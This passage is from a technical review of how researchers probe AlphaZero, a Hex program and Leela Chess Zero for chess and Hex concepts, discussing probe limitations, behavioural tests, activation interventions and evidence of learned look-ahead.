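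*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out a flaw in the measure. Accuracy on the random tags fell substantially when a random model supplied the activations, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Low selectivity is a reason for caution, but it doesn't cleanly separate the probe's contribution from the network's.

Control tasks don't transfer directly to chess, because they rely on inputs that recur, as words do, and most chess positions don't. McGrath and colleagues assigned each position a random number, and their probes scored zero on it everywhere. Even the most powerful probe would have scored zero, because nothing in a new position predicts a number drawn independently for it. This control can detect a leak between training and test positions, but it can't measure how much the probe itself computes.

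Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) devised a different control in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, for an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. The researchers rearranged the cells at random, in the same way for every board, and trained probes to recognise the same concepts from the network's activations on these boards. The scrambled boards contain the same information without the geometry of Hex. If a probe does well on real boards and badly on scrambled ones, the network is processing real Hex patterns in a way that makes them easier for a probe to detect.

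### Concepts spread over the board

A low probe score doesn't show that a concept is absent. McGrath and colleagues give the hypothetical example of 64 activations, one per square. All are 0 except the one on the square of the opponent's queen, which is positive if the side to move can capture the queen. A sparse probe may miss this concept even though the activations fully encode it.

To see how, suppose that the positive activation is 1, that the capture is possible in half of the positions, and that the queen is equally often on each square. Each activation is then 1 in one position out of 128. If the probe starts by predicting 0.5 for every position, putting a small weight $w$ on one square lowers the average squared error by about $0.008w$ and adds $\lambda w$ to the penalty. With λ = 0.01, the highest setting that McGrath and colleagues tried for numerical concepts, all the weights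 stay at zero and $r^2$ is 0. With λ = 0.003, their lowest, every square gets a nonzero weight and $r^2$ is about 0.85. Activations of 10 instead of 1 would need weights a tenth as large, so the penalty would have little effect. A sparse probe is therefore biased towards concepts that a network stores in a few strong activations.

A rise in score can also mean that training made the representation of a concept more compact. For example, the difference in piece counts between the two sides is already a weighted sum of the input planes, yet McGrath and colleagues could predict it only after training.

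### Concepts that occur together

High scores can also mislead because chess concepts are correlated. Suppose half of the test positions have opposite-coloured bishops, 46% have both bishops on dark squares and 4% have both on light squares. The rule "yes if $x+y>0.5$" detects a different concept, whether at least one bishop is on a light square. Yet it correctly classifies 96% of positions as having opposite-coloured bishops or not, a rescaled score of 0.92, using only the raw input.

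Testing on new positions doesn't expose the mistake, because positions from the same kind of games have the same correlations. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A better test would score the probe separately on positions where the two concepts differ, which here are the 4% in which the rule is always wrong. But a concept such as king safety involves attackers, pawns and open lines, so it is hard to be sure that one has thought of every correlate.

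A network may encode a concept without using it. Belinkov describes work by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained language models on data in which some property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' activations. The same is likely in AlphaZero. Each layer adds a correction to a copy of the previous layer's output, so many facts about the board may pass through because nothing removes them.

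### Behavioural tests

A network encodes a concept if a probe can read it from the activations, and uses the concept if changing that part of the activations changes the output accordingly. Behavioural tests can provide evidence of use without examining the activations. Lovering and colleagues built 100 Hex boards for each concept, on which the program wins if it plays the moves the concept calls for and loses otherwise. One such concept is the bridge, two pieces of the same colour that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player must fill the other.

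Failure on such a board shows that the program can't use the bridge when it matters. Passing is weaker evidence because, as Lovering and colleagues concede, a program that generally blocks opponents who are about to connect would pass all of their tests of this kind. Search can also find the reply by calculation, so a test of the network has to use the policy head without search.

Some failures are ambiguous too. A dead cell in Hex is one that can't affect the result, no matter which player fills it. A program that fills a dead cell in a won position wastes a move but still wins, so the move doesn't show that its network fails to distinguish dead cells from live ones. A test scored by wins and losses can't detect knowledge that winning doesn't require.

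### Interventions on activations

To test use directly, researchers can change the activations and watch the policy and value heads. The simplest method moves the activations along the probe's own weights until the probe gives a chosen value $t$:

$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \frac{t-g(\mathbf{z})}{\|\mathbf{w}\|^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

where $\|\mathbf{w}\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. In the bishops example the probe is $x+y-2h$. When both bishops are on light squares, the activations $(x,y,h)$ are (1, 1, 1) and the probe gives 0. To make it give 1, the formula changes the activations to about (1.17, 1.17, 0.67). No arrangement of bishops produces these numbers, so later layers receive an input unlike anything in training. McGrath and colleagues warn that such an intervention may make the later computation incoherent.

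Copying activations from a real position avoids impossible values but changes more than one fact. If we replace (1, 1, 1) with (1, 0, 0), the bishops stand on opposite colours, but the opponent's bishop has also moved to a dark square, and either fact might explain a change in the output. Changing the board itself has the same problem. McGrath and colleagues consider a queen pinned against its own king. Moving it out of danger would put the king in check, so we can't make "this queen can be captured" false without changing other concepts.

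The most convincing positive result would be an intervention with a specific effect. If pushing the activations towards "opposite colours" moved the value prediction towards a draw, and random pushes of the same size did not, the network would very probably be using that direction. The direction could still represent something correlated with the concept. A loss of playing strength after an intervention is weaker evidence, because almost any damage makes a network play worse.

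A null result, where deleting a direction leaves play unchanged, is harder to interpret. The network may store the concept in several places, so that deleting the one direction the probe found leaves the others working. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns in its subtitle that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. Training a fresh probe after the deletion shows whether the concept is still readable elsewhere. If it is, unchanged play doesn't show that the network could do without the concept.

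### What would show knowledge beyond what winning requires?

Neither kind of evidence is enough on its own. The table shows how they combine, assuming the same intervention method has worked for other concepts in the same network.

| Easier to read than from the input and an untrained network? | Does changing the concept's activations change the output as expected? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
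| no | no | a leftover from the input, or not encoded |
| no | yes | available without training, and used |
| yes | yes | learned for choosing moves or estimating the result |
| yes | no | learned, but not used for either output |

The last row would be the clearest sign of surplus knowledge. It would also be surprising, because AlphaZero's loss does not directly favor computing something that neither head uses. Such a concept would probably be a by-product of some other computation.

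Like material, a concept in the third row can go beyond what perfect play requires and still help a limited network estimate the result. Interventions can't show whether the network keeps the concept in more detail than its estimates need, but we can test this by comparing positions that get the same move probabilities and the same value. In the heap game, heaps of 4, 8 and 40 are all lost for the player to move. If a fully trained network gave the same outputs for all three, and a probe could still recover the size of the heap from its last layer, that layer would contain a distinction that the outputs don't need. We would then need the untrained baseline to determine whether the network had built up that distinction in training or merely failed to discard it. In chess the comparison can only be approximate, because two positions rarely get the same probabilities for every move, and a probe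 might use the small differences that remain.

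## Which human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero, and when do they appear?

McGrath and colleagues, including Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, carried out the founding study of what AlphaZero's network represents. It appeared as a preprint in November 2021 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* a year later. Using linear probes, the researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network, and many of these became readable during a short stretch early in training. Some concepts hardly became readable at all, and a few others were readable in earlier layers but less so in later ones.

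The researchers took positions from 100,000 randomly chosen games in ChessBase, an archive of human games, and computed about 200 concepts for each position. Ninety-three of these are scores from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, covering material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and passed pawns. The researchers chose this old version because the chess writers Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had already compared it with AlphaZero in their book *Game Changer* (2019). Stockfish's developers kept a hand-written function for some time after they added a neural network, and removed it in 2023 (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025).

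The researchers wrote the other 116 concepts themselves. These are narrower facts, such as whether a knight forks two pieces, whether both sides have a rook or queen on the same open file, or how many isolated pawns a side has.

Lovering and colleagues caution that human games differ from the games AlphaZero trained on, so the network may process their positions differently from those it reaches by itself.

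### The usual pattern

McGrath and colleagues plot each concept's probe score on a grid of training steps against layers. In many of the grids, the score is low on the raw input, and it is low at every layer from the start of training until roughly 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through the million-step run. After that point in training, the score rises steeply across the first layers and levels off, typically past layer 10 of 20.

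Stockfish's total score, which combines all its terms, is one example. Its $r^2$ starts to climb after 16,000 steps, exceeds 0.75 at layer 10 by 64,000 steps, and stops improving at about 128,000. A weighted sum of activations halfway through the network accounts for more than three quarters of the variation in the score. This is probably the least surprising result in the study. Stockfish's total estimates who stands better, and AlphaZero's network trains to predict who will win, so two good estimates were bound to largely agree. The result doesn't show whether the network reaches its estimate through anything like king safety or mobility.

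The researchers also probed a second AlphaZero, trained from different random starting weights, and its concepts developed in much the same way. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the particular starting weights, but it could still depend on the architecture and training settings, which both runs shared. The timing almost certainly depends on the settings. The program that plays the training games gets an updated copy of the network every 1,000 steps, and McGrath and colleagues expect that updating it more or less often would change when AlphaZero starts to play familiar openings.

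### Checks, captures and mates

Many of the custom concepts concern what a side can do on the next move. Probe accuracy for checks, threats and possible captures of the queen rises over the first layers of the trained network. One reason is that information crosses the board gradually, so the network can detect a rook's attack on a queen from two squares away several layers before it can detect one from the far end of the board.

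The mate-threat concept is true when the opponent could give checkmate immediately if the side to move passed. This takes more work to detect than a capture because the opponent must have a move that attacks the king, the king must have no safe square, and no piece may be able to block the attack or capture the attacker. The probe's accuracy on mate threats rises throughout the network, whereas its accuracy on most concepts levels off halfway through.

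All of these concepts help to estimate the outcome of the game. A player who overlooks a mate threat loses on the opponent's next move, so AlphaZero's search should give most of its visits to moves that stop the mate, and the network is trained to predict those visits. McGrath and colleagues take the mate-threat finding as evidence that the network itself looks at least one move ahead.

A capturable queen also explained the largest errors of a different probe, which predicted Stockfish's total score from layer 10 of the fully trained network. The researchers examined the test positions with the worst 0.05% of errors. In 12 of them the probe's prediction was better for White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. They attribute this to how the two programs search. Stockfish follows an exchange to its end before it evaluates the position, so its evaluation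 function can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

This explanation is plausible, and it means that what a network needs to represent depends on the search around it as well as on the game. But it rests on only twelve positions. The queen is also the most valuable piece a player can capture, so we would expect the largest errors to involve queens even if the explanation were wrong.

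### Material, imbalance and threats fade in later layers

Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance show a different pattern. In a well-trained network, their $r^2$ peaks at an early layer and then drops sharply. The imbalance score compares the two sides' mix of pieces and rewards a pair of bishops over a bishop and a knight. The drop for material in later layers appears after about 100,000 training steps. The match with Stockfish's threat score also improves at first and then gets worse as AlphaZero becomes stronger. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, fell to a tenth of its initial value at 100,000 steps, so the training schedule may partly explain the timing.

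McGrath and colleagues suggest two explanations for the fading. The network may use the information in a further calculation and then discard it, or the later layers may keep it in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

A toy example shows the difference between losing information about a concept and storing it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose an early layer holds a threat score $a$ and a king-safety score $k$, which are independent and have equal variance. If a later layer keeps only the sum $a+k$, because the value head needs nothing else, the best linear probe for $a$ has an $r^2$ of 0.5, and no probe can recover $a$ exactly. Suppose instead that the later layer holds $q$ and the product $qa$, where $q$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on some unrelated fact about the position. Multiplying $q$ by $qa$ gives $a$ exactly, but a linear probe has an $r^2$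 of 0.

A later layer might also keep a concept in linear form but spread it over many weak activations, and the probe could miss it because of its sparsity penalty. Fitting a linear probe without the penalty, and then a small nonlinear probe, would help separate the three explanations. If both failed, the layer would most likely have discarded the concept.

The researchers probed the network for two measures of material. One was Stockfish's score, which adjusts piece values to the position and the phase of the game. The other was a plain count, in which a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. The difference between the two sides' plain counts becomes easier to read with depth, so later layers still represent who is ahead in material, although they lose Stockfish's version of it. The material balance helps in estimating the result, but Stockfish's particular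 adjustments may be useful only within Stockfish.

McGrath and colleagues point out that Stockfish's threat score depends on both which pieces are under attack and how much Stockfish judges each threat to be worth. The probes read specific threats, such as a queen capture or a mate, with high accuracy. The network may therefore detect much the same threats as Stockfish but value them differently.

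### Pawns and bishops

The concepts that the probes could hardly read are disproportionately about pawns. One example is the number of a side's pawns on the same colour of square as its only bishop, which players care about because such pawns get in the bishop's way. The probes scored low on it even at the best layer and checkpoint, and they scored near zero on a few other concepts at every layer and checkpoint.

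McGrath and colleagues suspect the sparsity penalty here too, because there are more pawns on the board than other pieces and a probe needs weights on many squares to count them. The scale of a concept's values also matters, because halving them all has the same effect on $r^2$ as doubling the penalty. A count of isolated pawns seldom exceeds three, while one side's material can reach 39, so the same penalty is much stronger for the pawn count.

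Pawn structure helps to estimate the result, since passed pawns decide many endgames. AlphaZero would be unlikely to play so well without this information, so the low scores probably reflect the limits of the probes more than gaps in what AlphaZero represents. The network may also never compute some of these counts. An isolated pawn matters because it may be captured, and a network could represent the danger to each pawn without counting the isolated ones.

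Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, notes that in McGrath and colleagues' plots the network represents the bishop pair most clearly very late in training, in the middle to late layers. This timing seems odd because the bishop pair is so easy to work out from the input. However, having both bishops is usually worth less than a pawn, so it can hardly affect results while both sides are still losing whole pieces by accident. A network that learns to predict results would have little reason to represent it before the play improves.

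### Which concepts go with AlphaZero's estimate of the result?

To relate concepts to the output of the network, McGrath and colleagues predicted the value head's estimate from the concepts themselves:

$$\hat v = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c}+b)$$

$\mathbf{c}$ is a list of concept values for a position, and $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight per concept. Tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, as the value head does. The weights for each checkpoint were chosen to minimise the average absolute difference between $\hat v$ and the value head's output on 100,000 positions.

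"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" first estimated the network's evaluation of a position using only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If the weights were 0.2 for a pawn, 0.6 for a knight and 1.0 for a rook, a side with a rook against a knight and otherwise equal material would have an estimated value of tanh(0.4), or about 0.38. Dividing each weight by the pawn's gives the piece's value in pawns, here 3 for the knight and 5 for the rook. AlphaZero's piece values came close to the conventional ones after 128,000 training steps. It had no access to the conventional values, but they summarise which extra pieces tend to win games, so a program that predicts results well should arrive at something similar.

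The researchers then used six of Stockfish's scores, scaled so that their weights were comparable. In the journal version, which combines three training runs, McGrath and colleagues report that material and space were the first to have weights clearly different from zero, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but their weights grew substantially only from 32,000, about when the probes begin to detect these concepts. Imbalance got a small weight that soon returned to about zero. The preprint describes space as late and weak, so the finding on space is less secure than the others.

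By this measure, material, king safety, threats and mobility all help to estimate the result, but imbalance adds almost nothing. That fits with imbalance disappearing from the later layers, since preserving a score that barely affects the estimate would do little to help the network.

The evidence is indirect, because the concept values in this regression come from Stockfish's code, not from AlphaZero's activations. A positive weight for king safety means that the value head gives higher scores to positions where Stockfish rates the king as safe, but the value head could do this without computing king safety. The concepts also overlap. A side with more pieces usually has more mobility, so the regression can only roughly separate the effects of material and mobility.

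Kramnik's reading of AlphaZero's games supports the same order. The researchers played checkpoints from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps against each other and gave him 100 games from each neighbouring pair before he had seen the other results. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version, which he thought had only a crude grasp of material. The 64,000-step version won 79 games and lost one against the 32,000-step version, mainly, he thought, because it understood king safety better. At 128,000 steps he saw a much deeper sense of which attacks would succeed. His account is not fully independent of the concept list, because a grandmaster will naturally think in terms of material and king safety, but it did not rely on probes.

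Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, he chose ten tactical and ten quiet openings, and the checkpoints played 1,000 games from each set. The 64,000-step version was 365 Elo points stronger than the 32,000-step version in the tactical openings and 343 points stronger in the quiet ones. The 128,000-step version was stronger than the 64,000-step version by 152 points in the tactical openings and 123 in the quiet ones. The gaps between tactical and quiet openings are in the direction he expected, but they are small, and McGrath and colleagues call them circumstantial evidence.

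### Openings: AlphaZero's history and ours

AlphaZero's opening play did not repeat the history of human openings, which is some evidence against there being one natural route to understanding chess. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of move $i$. The untrained network treats the 20 legal first moves about equally, which gives 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy had dropped to 2.86 bits on average, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves. Human play became more varied over time. Most recorded games from before 1800 open with the king's pawn, and the entropy is 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, top players had reached 1.87 bits, equivalent to three or four equally likely moves.

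The human and AlphaZero records aren't quite comparable. The human figure for the early centuries comes from 135 games, mostly by players good enough that someone recorded their games, while AlphaZero's record includes its play as a complete beginner. AlphaZero's training games also include deliberate randomness, which gives every move some chance of being played.

AlphaZero's opening knowledge appeared suddenly. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the total probability it gave to the four most familiar replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20% to 80%. The network had learned the basic value of the pieces earlier, between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a sensible opening gives a program a real advantage only once it has learned enough about material to benefit.

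Separate training runs produced networks that preferred different opening moves. In the Ruy Lopez, White attacks a knight with a bishop on move three. Many players today consider two replies equally good for Black: moving the other knight to f6 (the Berlin defence) or pushing a pawn to a6. The table gives the probabilities from the policy heads of four fully trained networks.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
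|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Each network strongly prefers one of two moves that seem to be about equally good. Self-play could easily produce this preference. A small early lead for one move raises its prior, which brings it more visits in the search, and the policy head then learns to predict those visits. If both moves lead to equal games, the results never correct the preference. The two runs that McGrath and colleagues probed developed their concepts in the same way, so training seems to determine knowledge that affects the result more firmly than it determines choices that don't.

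For a long time, human players thought the Berlin defence slightly inferior, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. In the run that the researchers traced, AlphaZero adopted it after only about 100,000 training steps. In Go, by contrast, Lovering and colleagues recall that AlphaZero discovered some of the standard corner sequences that human players use, played them for a while during training, and then abandoned them.

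### Features that nobody defined in advance

Probes can find only the concepts that somebody has thought to define. To look for others, McGrath and colleagues broke each layer's activations down into a small number of recurring patterns. A layer has 256 numbers for each square, and the method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates them as

$$\hat{\mathbf{z}} \approx \boldsymbol{\Omega}\mathbf{F}$$

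where $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ is a table with 64 rows (one for each square) and 256 columns. Each of the 36 rows of $\mathbf{F}$ is a pattern across the 256 columns, and $\boldsymbol{\Omega}$ gives the strength of each pattern on each square. No entry can be negative, so patterns can only add up and never cancel out. The researchers then coloured in a chessboard according to the strength of each pattern and tried to work out what it stood for.

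Some of the patterns have a clear meaning. One in the first layer marks squares that a piece can reach diagonally in one direction, up to three squares away. Later layers extend such moves across the board. One in the third layer appears to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would help in judging exchanges. Another seems to mark good moves for the side to play, such as capturing an undefended queen. All of these are useful for choosing a move or estimating the result.

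Most patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. Many concept scores stop rising about halfway through the network, so McGrath and colleagues conclude that the concepts they tested mainly cover the earlier layers, and that the later layers either select moves or compute features not on their list. If AlphaZero has knowledge that goes beyond estimating results, the study could easily have missed it in the later layers.

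The researchers also tracked single activations. One of them responds to opposing pawns in the centre across all 20 layers. The last layer still has to encode where the pieces are, because the policy head must give probability to legal moves, so this activation isn't merely left over from earlier layers.

### Later probing of other chess engines

McGrath and colleagues did not share AlphaZero's weights, so researchers outside DeepMind couldn't repeat the study on it. Later work therefore uses other engines, most of which learned chess differently.

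Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of AlphaZero that also learns from self-play. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) continues the search in Leela for concepts that nobody defined in advance. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applies the Stockfish 8 terms to Leela without probing for them. It derives move probabilities from each layer and calculates how much those moves would change each Stockfish score on average. If a layer gives probability 0.6 to a move that wins a pawn and 0.4 to one that changes nothing, the expected gain in material is 0.6 pawns. This measures which concepts a layer's moves favour, so a layer could score high on a concept without encoding it in a readable form.

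*Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) reports that probes also find compact linear concepts in networks trained in a customisable version of chess. It cautions that finding a piece count in a network doesn't show that the network treats having fewer pieces as a sign of losing, the way a human player does.

Maia-2 and Maia-3 learned to predict human players' moves, and take a player's rating as an input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) varies this rating while keeping Maia-2's weights fixed, and probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts at each level. This separates the effects of skill and training, which AlphaZero's checkpoints combine. The concepts matter for Maia-2's mistakes. In 93.6% of the positions in a set of blunders, the network's low-rated predictions mishandled at least one concept that its high-rated predictions handled correctly.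 Litman finds that the depth of a computation can also vary within one network. When he raised the rating input of Maia-3, which has eight layers, from 700 to 2500, it processed forks between 0.5 and 0.9 layers deeper on average. Finding human concepts in either network is weak evidence about AlphaZero, because Maia learned from the moves of people who think in those concepts.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a 270-million-parameter transformer that learned from Stockfish's assessments of moves and plays at grandmaster level without search. Its early layers match human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers match them less well. In AlphaZero, only some concepts faded in this way. The probes were much less accurate on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, so probe scores on ordinary chess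 may depend partly on familiar arrangements of pieces. McGrath and colleagues used only ordinary human games, so the same could be true of their scores.

Stockfish's neural network is shallow, and its developers trained it on positions that chess engines had already scored. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023) compares it with Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation function and finds that the network can detect certain threats without search. This complicates McGrath and colleagues' explanation of the queen captures. By their reasoning, Stockfish's evaluation has little need to look ahead because its search follows exchanges to their end. Information about threats may help an evaluation even when the search would find the same threats later.

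Pálsson and Björnsson later tested how reliable concept probing is, using several kinds of probe on a world-class chess engine. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson concludes that a concept's probe score is only moderately correlated with its importance to the engine.

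## Does the network use the concepts that can be read from it?

Where researchers have tested this, the network mostly does use the concepts that can be read from it. Probe scores can't settle the question, so researchers have used other tests. In a study of Hex, they built boards that a player can win only by applying the concept. In the open chess engine Leela Chess Zero, they altered activations and measured the effect on the move probabilities. Leela's network uses information about moves that come after the next one.

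### In Hex, search finds the concepts first

Lovering and colleagues studied an AlphaZero-style program that Jones had trained on a 9 × 9 Hex board. Its network has eight layers of 512 units, and its search runs 64 simulations per move. Black moves first in Hex and always wins with perfect play. The program won 92% of its games as Black against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to this size.

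The researchers tested nine concepts, all small patterns on the board. Seven of them help the player who has them. Four of these, including the bridge, link pieces in the interior whatever the opponent does, and one links a piece to the edge. The remaining two concern ladders, which are runs of forced moves along an edge. The attacker wins a ladder if a friendly piece already stands in its path, and otherwise loses it. The other two concepts, dead cells and captured cells, mark places where nobody should play. If a player moves into captured cells, the opponent can reply in a way that makes the move useless.

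For each concept, the researchers trained probes on 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered at random. They tracked the probe scores alongside the scores on the forced-move boards described earlier, across 21 checkpoints.

About halfway through training, the program began to pass the forced-move tests when it used search, and the policy head began to pass them on its own later. Probe accuracy also started to rise only after the test results had, if a gain of 5% over the starting level counts as the start. Both levelled off near the end of training, by which time the program could use all seven helpful concepts to win. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the program finds the concepts through search and that the network learns them as it is trained to predict the search's visits.

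This order is what we'd expect from the training loop. On a bridge board the opponent threatens to complete a winning chain, so a search can find the loss within a few moves even if the network knows nothing about bridges. The policy head then learns the right reply from the visit counts. It is less certain that decodability comes later than play, because the two scores measure different things on different boards. A 5% gain in one may not be equivalent to a 5% gain in the other.

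Lovering and colleagues found that probes read short-term concepts, which win the game at once when used, best from the final layers, and long-term concepts, which only help, best from the middle layers. Networks with two and four layers show the same pattern. The researchers suggest that short-term concepts may need information from the whole board, which takes more layers to assemble, or that they are represented near the output because they directly affect the choice of move.

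The network also learned the geometry of the board, which isn't built into its architecture. The first layer has a separate list of weights for each cell, and the researchers compared these lists using dot products. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board. Like the concepts, this structure appeared only after the test results had begun to improve.

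The program did worst on dead and captured cells. At the end of training, it still wasted moves on these cells in about 25% of the tests, and the probes were also less accurate on these concepts. The loss doesn't reward winning quickly. In one won position, where most of the available moves had estimated values above 0.98 out of 1, the program took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. People who study Hex learn early to avoid dead cells, but doing so makes little difference to a program that is winning anyway. This is some evidence that the network learns a concept to the extent that it affects the result.

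Lovering and colleagues didn't alter any activations, and they say that their results don't establish that the representations cause the moves.

### How Leela's training differs from AlphaZero's

Researchers can intervene on Leela because its weights are public. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version with about 109 million weights. A slightly smaller version has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess by playing the policy head's moves without search.

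This version learned from games that an earlier Leela network played with search, not from its own games. It was trained to predict the earlier network's visit shares and the games' results. These targets are of the same kind as AlphaZero's, and Jenner and colleagues consider the objective similar. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes a third head that predicts how many moves remain in the game, so Leela is trained to predict more than the result and the choice of move.

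The network is also a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It keeps a list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. In each of its 15 layers, 24 attention heads let every square collect information from any other square, and a feed-forward step then processes each square separately. An attention entry is the weight that one square gives to another, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 of them. Leela's input, unlike AlphaZero's, also specifies which squares each kind of piece could reach from each square, so we shouldn't credit Leela with discovering how knights move.

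### Looking ahead to the next move but one

In one of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues use, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move because it has found the mate, something in its activations should represent the rook on h4 while the rook is still on d4.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that Leela's policy head solves but a much smaller network doesn't. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, so that the line of best play is clear. About 22,500 puzzles passed. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there.

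For each puzzle they made an altered board with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that ruins the winning move. They selected changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the small network's, which should favour subtle differences over obvious ones. Then they ran Leela on the original board but replaced its activations at one layer and one square with those from the altered board, a method called activation patching. If this makes the winning move less probable, the original activations on that square held information that the network needed.

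Patching the square of the third move (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so this would take a move from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, patching the most damaging one lowered the log odds by 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

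They also found that one attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square, here from h4 to g6. Setting that one attention entry to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

A probe could read the third move as well. The probe predicts the third move's target square $t_3$ from the activations $\mathbf{h}$ on each candidate square $y$ and on the first move's target square $t_1$:

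$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\big(\mathbf{h}_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,\mathbf{h}_{t_1}+c\big)$$

The probe learns the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The probe was right in 92% of puzzles when it read the network's activations after layer 12, and in 15% when it read those of a copy with random weights. It multiplies activations from two squares, so the result doesn't show that the third move is linearly decodable.

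Another experiment suggests that the network computes the effects of a piece on a square it hasn't reached yet. In the example, it would compute what happens after the knight is gone, rather than merely recognise h4 as a good square for a rook. Leela has heads whose attention follows the moves of one kind of piece, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. The researchers deleted the information these heads carry away from the third move's square, using only the heads for the piece that will land there. In the example, this would remove information about what a rook on h4 would attack. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move. Deleting the same entries in heads for other pieces had little effect.

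McGrath and colleagues inferred from probes for mate threats that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead. The evidence that Leela looks ahead is stronger because it comes from interventions, but it covers only hard tactical puzzles that Leela solves. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

### How far, and along how many lines?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer puzzles on the same network. Patching the square of the fifth move, the player's third, had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights. Seven moves is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

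The effect also depends on the pattern of squares. It is strong when the opponent has just captured the piece that the player moved and the player's next move lands somewhere new. It is weak when the player's next move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to, as in a recapture. The same patterns matter at the third and fifth moves, so Cruz proposes that the network reuses one mechanism at different depths. Heads also seem to specialise. The layer-12 head that Jenner and colleagues found matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in other puzzles.

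Jenner and colleagues tested a single line of play, which left open whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions in which Leela gives two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and each move has a clear continuation, and found only 609. Patching the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, so the network evaluates both continuations. But it doesn't have to compare them in any elaborate way, because the move probabilities must add up to 1, and anything that makes one move less attractive raises the probability of the others.

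Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Whether the network uses this information doesn't depend on that distinction, because the activations carry information about a later move, and changing them changes which first move the network chooses.

### When the network finds the right move and plays another

A network can use a concept without following it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* derives a move from each of Leela's layers and finds that playing strength rises steeply in the last layers, from a rating of 1,117 at layer 11 to 2,268 at the output. Information about the third move also reaches the square of the first move in these layers.

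Yet in some puzzles, which the researchers call forgotten puzzles, the network has the solution at an intermediate layer but loses it by the output. With filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces the solution with a quiet move.

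Look-ahead still works in these positions. A probe reads the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and patching that move's square still has an unusually large effect. In one forgotten puzzle, a mate in two, the network gives the right move a probability of 5.8%. Deleting the single attention entry that carries information about the third move lowers this to 1.0%, so the information affects the output but does not determine it.

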